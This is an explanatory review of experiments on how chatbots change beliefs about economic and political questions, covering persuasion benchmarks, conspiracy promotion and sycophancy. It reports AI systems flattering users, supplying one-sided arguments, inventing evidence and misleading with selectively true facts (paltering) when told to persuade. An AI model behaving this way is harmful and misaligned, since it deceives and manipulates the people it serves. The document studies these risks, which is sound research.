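
Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models on two policy questions: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower resident tuition at state colleges. Both questions measure policy attitudes, not misconceptions.

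In the first of two experiments, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and for lower tuition. They raised opposition to the wage increase by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a campaign advertisement in an earlier study. They raised support for lower tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall in both experiments, and Grok was the least.

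The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction to use facts from the 2025 experiments. The table shows the effect of each, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the chatbot's side:

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
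| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the evidence for harm is much stronger. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points (confidence interval roughly 1 to 8), and GPT-5 lost more. The gains for Claude and Grok are all small compared with their margins of error. DiGiuseppe and Robison also used GPT-4.1 but let it choose its own arguments, which may have avoided this loss.

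To find out what the successful chatbots did differently, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten features. Conversations with more named sources and numbers produced no more change than those with fewer. This seems to conflict with the findings on information density, although a chatbot can make many checkable claims without naming a source. Conversations produced less change when the chatbot challenged the user more directly, and more when it suggested actions such as calling a state representative.

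Cause and effect could easily be reversed in these last two patterns. A chatbot has more to challenge when someone keeps disagreeing, and suggesting a phone call makes more sense when someone already seems convinced. The researchers warn against treating the patterns as causal.

### Simple or difficult language

Arguments can fail because they are too simple for the listener. Ross and colleagues recruited 477 people to test this in a third experiment on financial misconceptions. Participants rated their own knowledge on a seven-level scale, from much less than most investors to among the most knowledgeable. The chatbot then argued against their misconception at their own level, or at least three levels above or below it.

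The researchers made the differences between levels very obvious. In the system prompt for the lowest level, they banned words such as "stocks" and "portfolio" and suggested phrases like "don't put all your eggs in one basket". For the highest level, they asked for graduate-level finance and a professional analyst's vocabulary.

Arguments matched to the person's level reduced belief by 54.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Arguments below the person's level reduced it by only about 26 points, and people who got them found them less convincing and thought the chatbot was less competent. Arguments above the person's level reduced belief by about 67 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from the matched result.

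Some of the 28.65-point gap may come from who was in each group. The overly simple arguments were three levels below the recipient's own level, so everyone who received them had placed themselves in the middle or above. In the researchers' first experiment, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable changed their minds less, even though everyone got the same kind of chatbot. The researchers again excluded people unevenly, keeping 80 percent of the group with overly simple arguments but only 44 percent of the matched group, which could make matching look more effective than it was.

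The result still suggests that simple language could make economic corrections less convincing to people who already know some economics. DiGiuseppe and Robison told their chatbot to use simple language, which may have made it less convincing to those participants.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check more than 466,000 claims. It rated 81 percent of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the system prompt told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies.

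Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy, but by less. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies each time, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among the openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

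The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

These figures imply nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average set-up. A chatbot like this could convince someone that tax cuts don't pay for themselves while giving them several new false beliefs about tax.

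The inaccurate claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it persuaded people no better. More likely, a model pushed to produce many factual claims goes beyond those it can make reliably. If so, a developer could make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, as long as it still had enough facts to use.

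People are poor at spotting the errors. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The participants' answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

### Whether true claims have an advantage

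If people can't tell which claims are false, a chatbot might spread a misconception as easily as it corrects one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), including some of the researchers behind the original conspiracy-belief experiment, tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

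The first three experiments all used GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The researchers allowed both versions to invent evidence. In the third experiment, they instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
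|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot raised belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because everyone started near the middle of the scale and the two groups moved in opposite directions. People also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative when it argued for the theory, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

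Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told people it might have misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, and people misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

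A fourth experiment tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised participants' belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite instructions to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they posted. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

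Instructing the chatbot to be accurate made its arguments for the theories almost two-thirds less effective but barely weakened its arguments against them. This comparison is weaker than the one between arguing for and against a theory, because each experiment had different participants, and those in the third were about ten years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in all three experiments, so the participants probably didn't differ much in how easy they were to persuade.

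The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. The average change in the other conversations, *m*, follows from the overall rise of 4.55 points:

0.852 × *m* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

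*m* ≈ 7.8

The rise was roughly 4 points smaller than the standard version's 11.9 points because the model's arguments were weaker, and another 3 points smaller because it sometimes changed sides.

### Building a false case from true facts

An accuracy instruction would probably give less protection against economic misconceptions. There are few true facts that support the idea that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs into evidence against it. Economic misconceptions often contain some truth, because most policies benefit somebody. A chatbot could argue that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, or that trade deficits destroy jobs, by using facts like these:

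| True statement | What the chatbot leaves out |
|---|---|
| In 56 of 65 studies, rent control lowered rents in the controlled homes | In 14 of 17 studies, it raised rents in other homes |
| Rent control in San Francisco made tenants about 20 percent less likely to move | Their landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 percent |
| A California study found no robust evidence that stricter rent control changed how many rental homes cities added | In 11 of 16 studies, rent control reduced new construction |
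| Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated at least 2 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011 | A trade deficit doesn't generally lower total employment when the economy is near full employment |

Someone who checked only the statements on the left would find nothing wrong. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and there are signs of it in their experiments. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points with the standard model and by 5.1 points when the model was told to be accurate.

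None of these experiments tested an accuracy instruction on an economic misconception. A model arguing for rent control would be less likely to switch sides, because it could draw on many true facts. The 7.8-point rise from conversations in which the model did promote the conspiracy theory may therefore be a better guide to the effect than the overall rise of 4.6 points. Even 7.8 could be too low, because the arguments still available to the model would be stronger than those for a conspiracy theory.

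Models may also be more willing to argue for a doubtful economic policy than for a conspiracy theory. GPT-5 and the other models that Chen and colleagues tested almost always argued either side of the minimum wage question. This is reasonable, since people can support or oppose a minimum wage for many reasons. But a request to make the case for rent control looks much the same, and a model could easily repeat the false claim about housing supply in response.

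A chatbot that argues for the economists' view can mislead people in the same way. If it describes only the harms of rent control, the user may never learn that the policy helps existing tenants. A developer could tell the chatbot to include the strongest evidence against its position, but this might make it less persuasive. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues rated, people changed their views less when the chatbot admitted more uncertainty and discussed more trade-offs.

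## When a conversation strengthens the false belief

A chatbot that argues against a false belief might make the person believe it more strongly, as in the backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported. A chatbot that doesn't argue might also leave the person more confident, because they explain the belief and hear no objection. Almost all the chatbots in the experiments so far had instructions to persuade. People who ask a chatbot about rent control in everyday use don't write such instructions, so the second risk matters more for them.

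### A chatbot that only discusses the belief

Ross and colleagues tested both kinds of conversation, though on personal finance rather than economic policy. In their first experiment, they tested whether a chatbot could correct financial misconceptions. They collected finance professors' reasons for rejecting ten common beliefs, such as that real estate is always a safe investment, and put the relevant reasons in GPT-4o's system prompt with an instruction to correct the misconception. Average belief fell a long way, to near zero on a scale from −100 to 100, so the typical participant ended up unsure rather than convinced of the opposite. This result comes from only 239 of the 423 participants, because the researchers dropped almost all the others for sending fewer than three relevant messages.

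In the second experiment, one group talked with a chatbot that only discussed the belief. To help the user reflect, Ross and colleagues used a system prompt instructing the model to find out why the user held the belief, refer to the user's own reasoning and "maintain neutrality". The table compares this undirected conversation with the other three groups. The average changes are relative to the people who did an unrelated task, adjusted for starting belief and topic.

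| Group | Became more convinced by at least 5 points | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 10.8% | – |
| Wrote out their own reasons | 19.6% | +0.8 |
| Undirected conversation | 27.6% | +2.4 |
| Corrective conversation | 8.3% | −49.1 |

Arguing with people did not entrench them. Those who had the corrective conversation became more convinced of their false belief about as rarely as those who only defined financial terms. Even if everyone the researchers excluded for sending too few relevant messages had become entrenched as often as people in the undirected group, the corrective group's rate would have been only about 13 percent. The correction also moved people further when they held the belief more firmly, by about 6 points for every 10 points higher they started.

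The undirected conversation did entrench people, even though the average barely changed. One possible reason is that other people became less convinced and cancelled out the rise, but the numbers don't require this. Suppose 17 extra people in every 100 become more convinced by 16 points each, which is close to what the researchers' counts for rises of different sizes imply. If nobody else changes, the average rises by:

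(17 × 16) / 100 = 2.7 points

The experiment's average has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way, so a rise of 2.7 points can't be distinguished from no change. The experiment was large enough to show that more people became entrenched, but too small to show whether belief rose slightly overall.

### Why discussion might entrench a belief

About half of the extra entrenchment may have come from people's own explanations. Before the undirected conversation, participants wrote down why they found the statement convincing, and the researchers gave this text to the chatbot as the user's opening message. People who wrote out their reasons but didn't talk to a chatbot also became entrenched more often, by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 16.8 points for the undirected conversation. Thinking up reasons for a belief seems to strengthen it when nothing prompts people to consider reasons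 against it.

The chatbot's replies presumably account for the rest. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with each of the ten misconceptions, and with ten correct statements, five times each. On average, its ratings showed agreement with several of the misconceptions, and on some topics they switched between agreement and disagreement from one attempt to the next. The chatbot could therefore have supported a participant's misconception. Ross and colleagues also suggest that discussing a belief without challenging it makes the belief seem reasonable, even if the chatbot never endorses it.

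They did not test this explanation directly. The ratings come from separate questions to the model, and a model that stays neutral in conversation may not express the same views there. If its wavering caused the entrenchment, entrenchment should have been more common on the statements GPT-4o agreed with than on those it rejected. Some of the wavering may be reasonable. The claim that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable is wrong about fees, but the funds do hold nearly the same shares.

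The result is harder to apply to everyday use because this chatbot had instructions not to push the user either way, whereas an ordinary chatbot can say that a claim is wrong. The experiment is good evidence about a chatbot that a company has designed to listen without taking sides, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone defends a belief about tax cuts to ChatGPT.

### How much ordinary chatbots agree with users

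Without special instructions, a chatbot may raise objections, but it may also tell users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for what they already think. It comes partly from training in which developers reward a model for replies that people like. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?" The chatbot is likely to encourage that belief, and to be just as encouraging to someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

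The largest test of how this affects people's choices is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how much to invest in a stock fund, how much of a prize to share and whether to support a government policy. Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes.

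The researchers used two versions of the chatbot. The ordinary version had a short system prompt with instructions to keep the conversation friendly and concise. The extra-sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, chosen at random. Participants opened the conversation with a ready-made message, which they could edit, describing the decision and which way they were leaning.

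To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that a chatbot might raise and had another language model identify them in the conversations. With the ordinary chatbot, 62 percent of the arguments supported the user's leaning and 38 percent opposed it:

62 / 38 = 1.63

The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's side than against it. With the extra-sycophantic version, the share of arguments supporting the user rose to 77 percent, or more than three for every opposing one.

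The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary version, and the researchers found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. Participants didn't seem to want more flattery. They rated the extra-sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

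### Flattered users still moved towards each other

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking with the ordinary chatbot brought users who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a conversation, the two sides' decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. With one, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields they surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the two sides would end up further apart, as they should if sycophancy makes people more extreme.

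In one published conversation, for example, a participant had to split $1,000 between a savings account and a riskier stock fund, and was leaning towards savings. The chatbot agreed that savings could bring peace of mind and asked whether a 15 percent fall in the fund would be upsetting. The participant said it would. The chatbot again approved of the caution but suggested putting a small part, perhaps a fifth, in the fund, and the participant invested $200. The language model that rated the conversations gave this chatbot 8 out of 9 for agreement and 7 out of 9 for flattery, even though its only concrete suggestion was to put some money in the fund, the option the participant was leaning against.

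The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the 30 decisions had only two options, so people who became slightly less sure could show it only by switching to the other option. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured how certain people were about those three decisions instead of what they chose, the overall narrowing fell to about 0.14 standard deviations.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people are better informed, but there is some evidence that they were. Seven of the decisions had a correct answer, and people's errors on those were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary conversation. One of the seven is close to a common tax misconception. Participants had to estimate the tax on an income of $50,000 when the federal rate was 10 percent on the first $20,000 and 20 percent on the rest, with a state tax of 5 percent on everything. The correct answer is:

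0.10 × 20,000 + 0.20 × 30,000 + 0.05 × 50,000 = $10,500

Someone who thinks the higher rate applies to all of a person's income would answer $12,500. But the instructions explained that it doesn't, so the task mostly tested whether people could apply a rule they had just read.

### The decisions about policy

Three of the decisions come closest to economic policy. In one, people rated their support for a bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. In another, they decided how much of a contest winner's $3 to give to the loser, knowing there was a 75 percent chance that performance had decided the winner and a 25 percent chance that a coin flip had. In the third, they chose how much the government should spend to cure a disease that would make 100 people ill for a month.

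The ordinary chatbot did not push people significantly further apart on any of the three policy decisions. The only decision with even weak evidence of that was how much to pay for two bags of coffee. The size of the effect on policy is much less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann combine eight decisions with a moral side, including these three and tasks such as giving money to a stranger. They estimate that the gap on those eight shrank by 0.07 standard deviations, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 0.21 to a widening of 0.07. The ordinary chatbot may have brought people together on policy or had no effect.

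None of these decisions involved correcting a misconception. With 10 percent inflation, a household that spends $50,000 a year pays about $5,000 more, so it would roughly break even under the bill. A household that spends less would gain, and one that spends more would lose. People can therefore reasonably disagree about the bill, and a chatbot that brings supporters and opponents closer together hasn't made either side more correct.

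### What extra sycophancy changed

With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the two sides' decisions ended up about as far apart as if nobody had talked to a chatbot, so the added flattery cancelled the narrowing seen with the ordinary chatbot but didn't reverse it. GPT-4o still brought people slightly closer together when instructed to be extra sycophantic, while GPT-5.2 didn't. Even with the ordinary chatbot, users moved less towards the other side in conversations where it raised a larger share of arguments for their own side.

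Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how sure they were that the best choice lay on the side they chose. After the extra-sycophantic conversation, the two sides were 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure than without a conversation. After the ordinary conversation, they were slightly closer together, but the estimate was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

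Researchers usually measure economic misconceptions by how strongly people agree with a statement, which is probably more like confidence than like a decision about how many dollars to invest. If so, an ordinary chatbot might weaken a misconception less than the effect on decisions suggests, and a very sycophantic one could strengthen it.

The extra-sycophantic chatbot may also have improved people's accuracy less than the ordinary one did. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.04 standard deviations with the extra-sycophantic version, which could be no improvement at all, and by 0.12 with the ordinary one. The difference between the two is not quite statistically significant. On the other decisions, people became more certain they had chosen well after the extra-sycophantic conversation than after the ordinary one. They seem to have treated agreement as evidence, even though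 it came with less information.

### Users who discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model of why a flattering chatbot can still bring people together. In the model, the chatbot has an honest estimate of the right answer but shades it towards the user's side. A user who expects this subtracts the usual amount of flattery before taking the advice, much as an employer discounts a glowing reference from someone who praises everybody. The user's new estimate is a weighted average, where *w* is the weight they give to the advice:

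new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × (advice with the expected flattery removed)

As an invented example, suppose one person thinks a tax cut will raise revenue by $20 billion and another thinks it will lower revenue by $60 billion. The chatbot's honest estimate is a loss of $40 billion, but it shades this by $10 billion towards each user. It tells the first person to expect a loss of $30 billion and the second to expect a loss of $50 billion. If both know about the shading, both work out that the honest figure is a loss of $40 billion. With a weight of one quarter on the advice, their new estimates are:

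first person: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−40) = 5

second person: 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × (−40) = −55

The gap between them falls from $80 billion to $60 billion, exactly as it would have if the chatbot had not flattered anyone. If they take the advice at face value, their estimates become 7.5 and −57.5, and the gap falls only to $65 billion. In general, the gap changes by:

*w* × [2 × (actual flattery − expected flattery) − starting gap]

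The gap therefore grows only if the unexpected part of the flattery is more than half the starting gap, which is $40 billion in this example. A chatbot could widen the gap only by telling the two people very different things without their suspecting it.

The model fits the experiment's main results. People moved towards each other when the chatbot was about as sycophantic as they were used to, but not when it was more sycophantic. Those who used AI at least once a week moved closer together by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that experienced users know how much to discount for sycophancy. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the chatbot's advice more weight.

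The model also shows why a smaller gap is poor evidence of correction. Suppose the chatbot's honest but wrong estimate is that the tax cut will raise revenue by $30 billion. The two people's estimates become $22.5 billion and −$37.5 billion. The gap again falls to $60 billion, but the person who believed that tax cuts raise revenue now believes it more strongly, without any flattery. If Ross and colleagues are right that GPT-4o wavered on the financial misconceptions, some of their participants could have become entrenched in this way. Users can learn to discount flattery much more easily than an error they don't know about.

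Other theorists have reached a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated conversations. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can end up in what the model's creators call "delusional spiraling". The user suggests an idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also supports. This cycle can't develop in Conlon and Schwardmann's model because it includes only one piece of advice. Their participants also had only a few minutes with the chatbot and faced a new decision each time.

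### Sycophancy on polarised political issues

People may react differently when the subject is part of their political identity. Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). The first experiment used GPT-4o and covered gun control, and the second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

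The title describes the results for chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard chatbots in that study had no effect on people's political attitudes, and that the versions designed to agree or disagree with users shifted those attitudes only some of the time. Their own findings are fairly similar. In both studies, an ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme on average, but extra sycophancy pushed them in that direction.

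Rathje and colleagues' experiments covered topics that overlap with economic policy, but they measured policy attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone became more convinced of a false belief, such as that each immigrant takes a citizen's job.

Whether agreement hardens political divisions may also depend on which party the chatbot seems to support. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans had short conversations with chatbots presented as supporters of the participant's own party or the other one. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. The conversations reduced hostility between the parties and made them seem less far apart when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing as a supporter of the participant's own party or by agreeing as a supporter of the other.

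DiGiuseppe and Robison created the opposite situation by warning people that the chatbot was biased towards the other party. It then disagreed with them, as a political opponent would. People might resist the same correction less if it came from a chatbot they saw as sharing their politics. But the experiment on partisan expectations measured how people saw the parties, and someone can feel warmer towards the other party without giving up a false belief about trade.

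### Longer conversations and stored context

The experiments may miss sycophancy that builds up over time. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University says her research found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. She also warns that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. Someone who asks "Why does rent control work?" may therefore get a more favourable reply than someone who asks whether it works.

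Conversations may drift in this way because the chatbot has more information about what the user thinks the longer they talk. Notes stored from earlier conversations could have the same effect by revealing the user's politics before they type anything. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann tested this. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had only what participants wrote about the decision, and Ross and colleagues' chatbot had only the person's statement, rating and reasons.

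Longer conversations also have room for more counter-evidence, so they won't necessarily be worse. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users with opposing views moved closer together in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Conversation length itself made no difference, but all the conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes, too narrow a range to show what happens over an hour or several weeks.

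### Why the two main experiments seem to disagree

Ross and colleagues conclude that discussing a misconception with a chatbot can entrench it, while Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that talking to a sycophantic chatbot tends to improve people's judgement. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Ross and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The financial misconception each person believed most | Decisions people had just read about |
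| Starting positions | Everyone on the mistaken side | People leaning in opposite directions |
| Instruction to the chatbot | Discuss the belief and stay neutral | Have a friendly, concise conversation |
| Length | Apparently a single exchange | About nine messages |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 |
| Comparison group | People who defined financial terms | People who decided without a conversation |
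| Main measure | How many people became more convinced | Gap between the two sides' average decisions |
| Participants | US adults aged 25 to 65 in full-time work | US adults who resembled the population in age, sex and race |

The model probably isn't the reason, since Conlon and Schwardmann also used GPT-4o, and the ordinary version of it brought the two sides 0.18 standard deviations closer together. The participants probably aren't the reason either, since both teams recruited Americans through Prolific. Both teams also had a comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot.

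The different measures explain much of the apparent conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that each side moved about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, starting beliefs had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so a similar shift would be a fall of roughly 3.5 points. This conversion is rough because Ross and colleagues selected people's strongest beliefs, which probably narrowed the spread. Their confidence interval for the undirected conversation runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 9, which includes a 3.5-point fall, so the average results do not clearly conflict.

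Ross and colleagues' most worrying result was the number of people who became more convinced. Conlon and Schwardmann can't confirm or contradict it because they recorded which way people leaned before the conversation but not how strongly. Some of their participants could have become more extreme even as the two sides moved closer together on average.

The chatbots' instructions probably also caused a real difference. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was free to raise objections, and more than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning. Ross and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to explore the user's reasons and remain neutral, apparently in a single reply. It therefore had less opportunity and less encouragement to give people a reason to change their minds.

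How strongly people hold their views could matter just as much. Someone who has thought for a minute about how to divide a prize has little reason to defend their view, but a person who has believed for years that property is a safe investment may have bought a house because of it. Many people's views on housing supply are weakly held, like those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but an agreeable chatbot may be more likely to reinforce a settled conviction, such as the belief that landlords are to blame for high rents.

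Neither experiment had people discuss an economic policy misconception with a chatbot that was free to agree or disagree. DiGiuseppe and Robison used such misconceptions but told every chatbot to correct them, so their study doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would have volunteered the economists' position to someone who had just praised rent control.

A direct test would add two groups to their experiment, one that discusses the same misconceptions with an ordinary chatbot and one that has no conversation. The researchers would need to count the people who became more convinced, using a scale with enough room at the top to record the increase. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running a related experiment at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy when they use AI for advice on economically important decisions.

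## Whether the change lasts and alters policy views

DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people about their misconception again right after the conversation and did not follow up later. People who have just read three rounds of argument remember most of it, but a month later, after hearing more speeches about foreign goods and closed factories, they may return to their earlier belief. Even if the correction lasts, it may not change which policies they support, and those who do change their support may not act on it.

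### How much of the effect remains

To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers contact both the conversation group and the comparison group again:

share remaining = later treatment effect / immediate treatment effect

If the conversation group scores 10 points lower than the comparison group on the day of the conversation and 4 points lower a month later, 40 percent of the effect remains.

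Studies have found very different results on how long the effects of AI conversations last. Costello and colleagues found no significant fading of the effect on conspiracy beliefs after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their British participants after one month and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect on political opinions remained. At that rate, a 9-point shift, about what a conversation with GPT-4o produced, would shrink to 3 to 4 points.

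Of the studies that followed up with participants, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closest to economic policy. In this experiment, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to strengthen each person's view on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy, to weaken that view, or to talk about something non-political. The conversations made people less confident in their views, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot could make anyone more confident.

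This result is mildly reassuring about entrenchment, although people who were already very confident could not become much more confident. The experiment also measured confidence in political views of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether people gave up false beliefs or became less sure of reasonable ones.

These results may differ partly because of what people hear after the conversation. Few people hear new arguments for an obscure conspiracy theory every week, but arguments about taxes and immigration are constantly in the news. Economic misconceptions are probably like political opinions in this way, since politicians and advertisers keep repeating that buying American makes the country richer.

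If so, the correction in the economics experiment could fade considerably. If the conversation itself caused 1.0 points of the 1.20-point drop in agreement, about 0.4 points would remain after a month at the rate that changes in British political opinions faded. Nearly the whole point would remain if the effect lasted as well as the change in conspiracy beliefs did. Only a follow-up on economic misconceptions can narrow that range.

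### Persuading people towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could make people's policy attitudes more moderate. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out anyone who chose the middle answer, 4 (keep support at its current level). The others talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For the treatment group, the system prompt gave GPT-4o fact-checked arguments and told it to persuade the person to choose 4.

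The main measure was the distance between a person's answer and the middle:

distance = |answer − 4|

Someone who moves from 7 to 5 ends up 1 point away from 4 instead of 3 points away. The persuasive chatbot reduced the average distance from 4 by 0.39 points more than the comparison chatbot did (confidence interval 0.26 to 0.52). It also narrowed the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative from 1.86 to 1.58 points. Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before, so the average effect came from a minority who moved, some by three points.

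The comparison chatbot's system prompt included instructions to make people feel validated and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance", although Walter describes the chatbot as neutral. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that argued for moderation with one that encouraged people in their views. The encouragement doesn't seem to have inflated the result much, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the comparison group stayed the same.

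About a month later, the same people received an invitation to a survey that looked unrelated. It came from a different researcher account and had a new layout and extra questions on other subjects, so participants had little reason to connect it with the chatbot or to give the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Seventy percent took part. The original conversation had changed their beliefs about as much as it had changed those of the full sample, so the people who dropped out were probably not just those the chatbot had failed to persuade.

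The difference between the groups was still statistically significant at the follow-up, which had about 570 participants. If their answers varied as much as before, the difference had to be at least roughly 0.16 points to be significant. So at least about two-fifths of the original effect remained, and possibly all of it.

The second experiment compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with plain text. Participants rated the statement that the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, again on a seven-point scale, and Walter again left out those in the middle. Some talked with GPT-4o. Others talked with a participant who held the opposite view, who earned a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion. A third group read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had to work from.

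The people who read the list moved furthest towards the middle, followed by those who talked with the chatbot. The change among those who talked with a human was too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the chatbot did about as well as the humans and the list. In the election-rumour experiment, too, articles worked about as well as a chatbot covering the same material.

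People enjoyed the chatbot more than the alternatives and felt that it addressed their own concerns better. But neither rating predicted who changed their mind once Walter controlled for how much people said they had learned and how much they trusted the source. Within the chatbot group, people moved less when the chatbot raised more arguments. That appears to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about checkable claims, but a chatbot may raise more arguments because the person keeps rejecting them.

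The second experiment had no group that answered the question twice without any persuasion, so part of the movement is probably regression to the mean. The human persuaders are a rough substitute for that group, because their job was to change someone else's mind. Their own answers moved 0.12 points towards the middle, and the people they were trying to persuade did not move significantly further. But those people argued with them, so persuasion may explain some of the persuaders' movement too.

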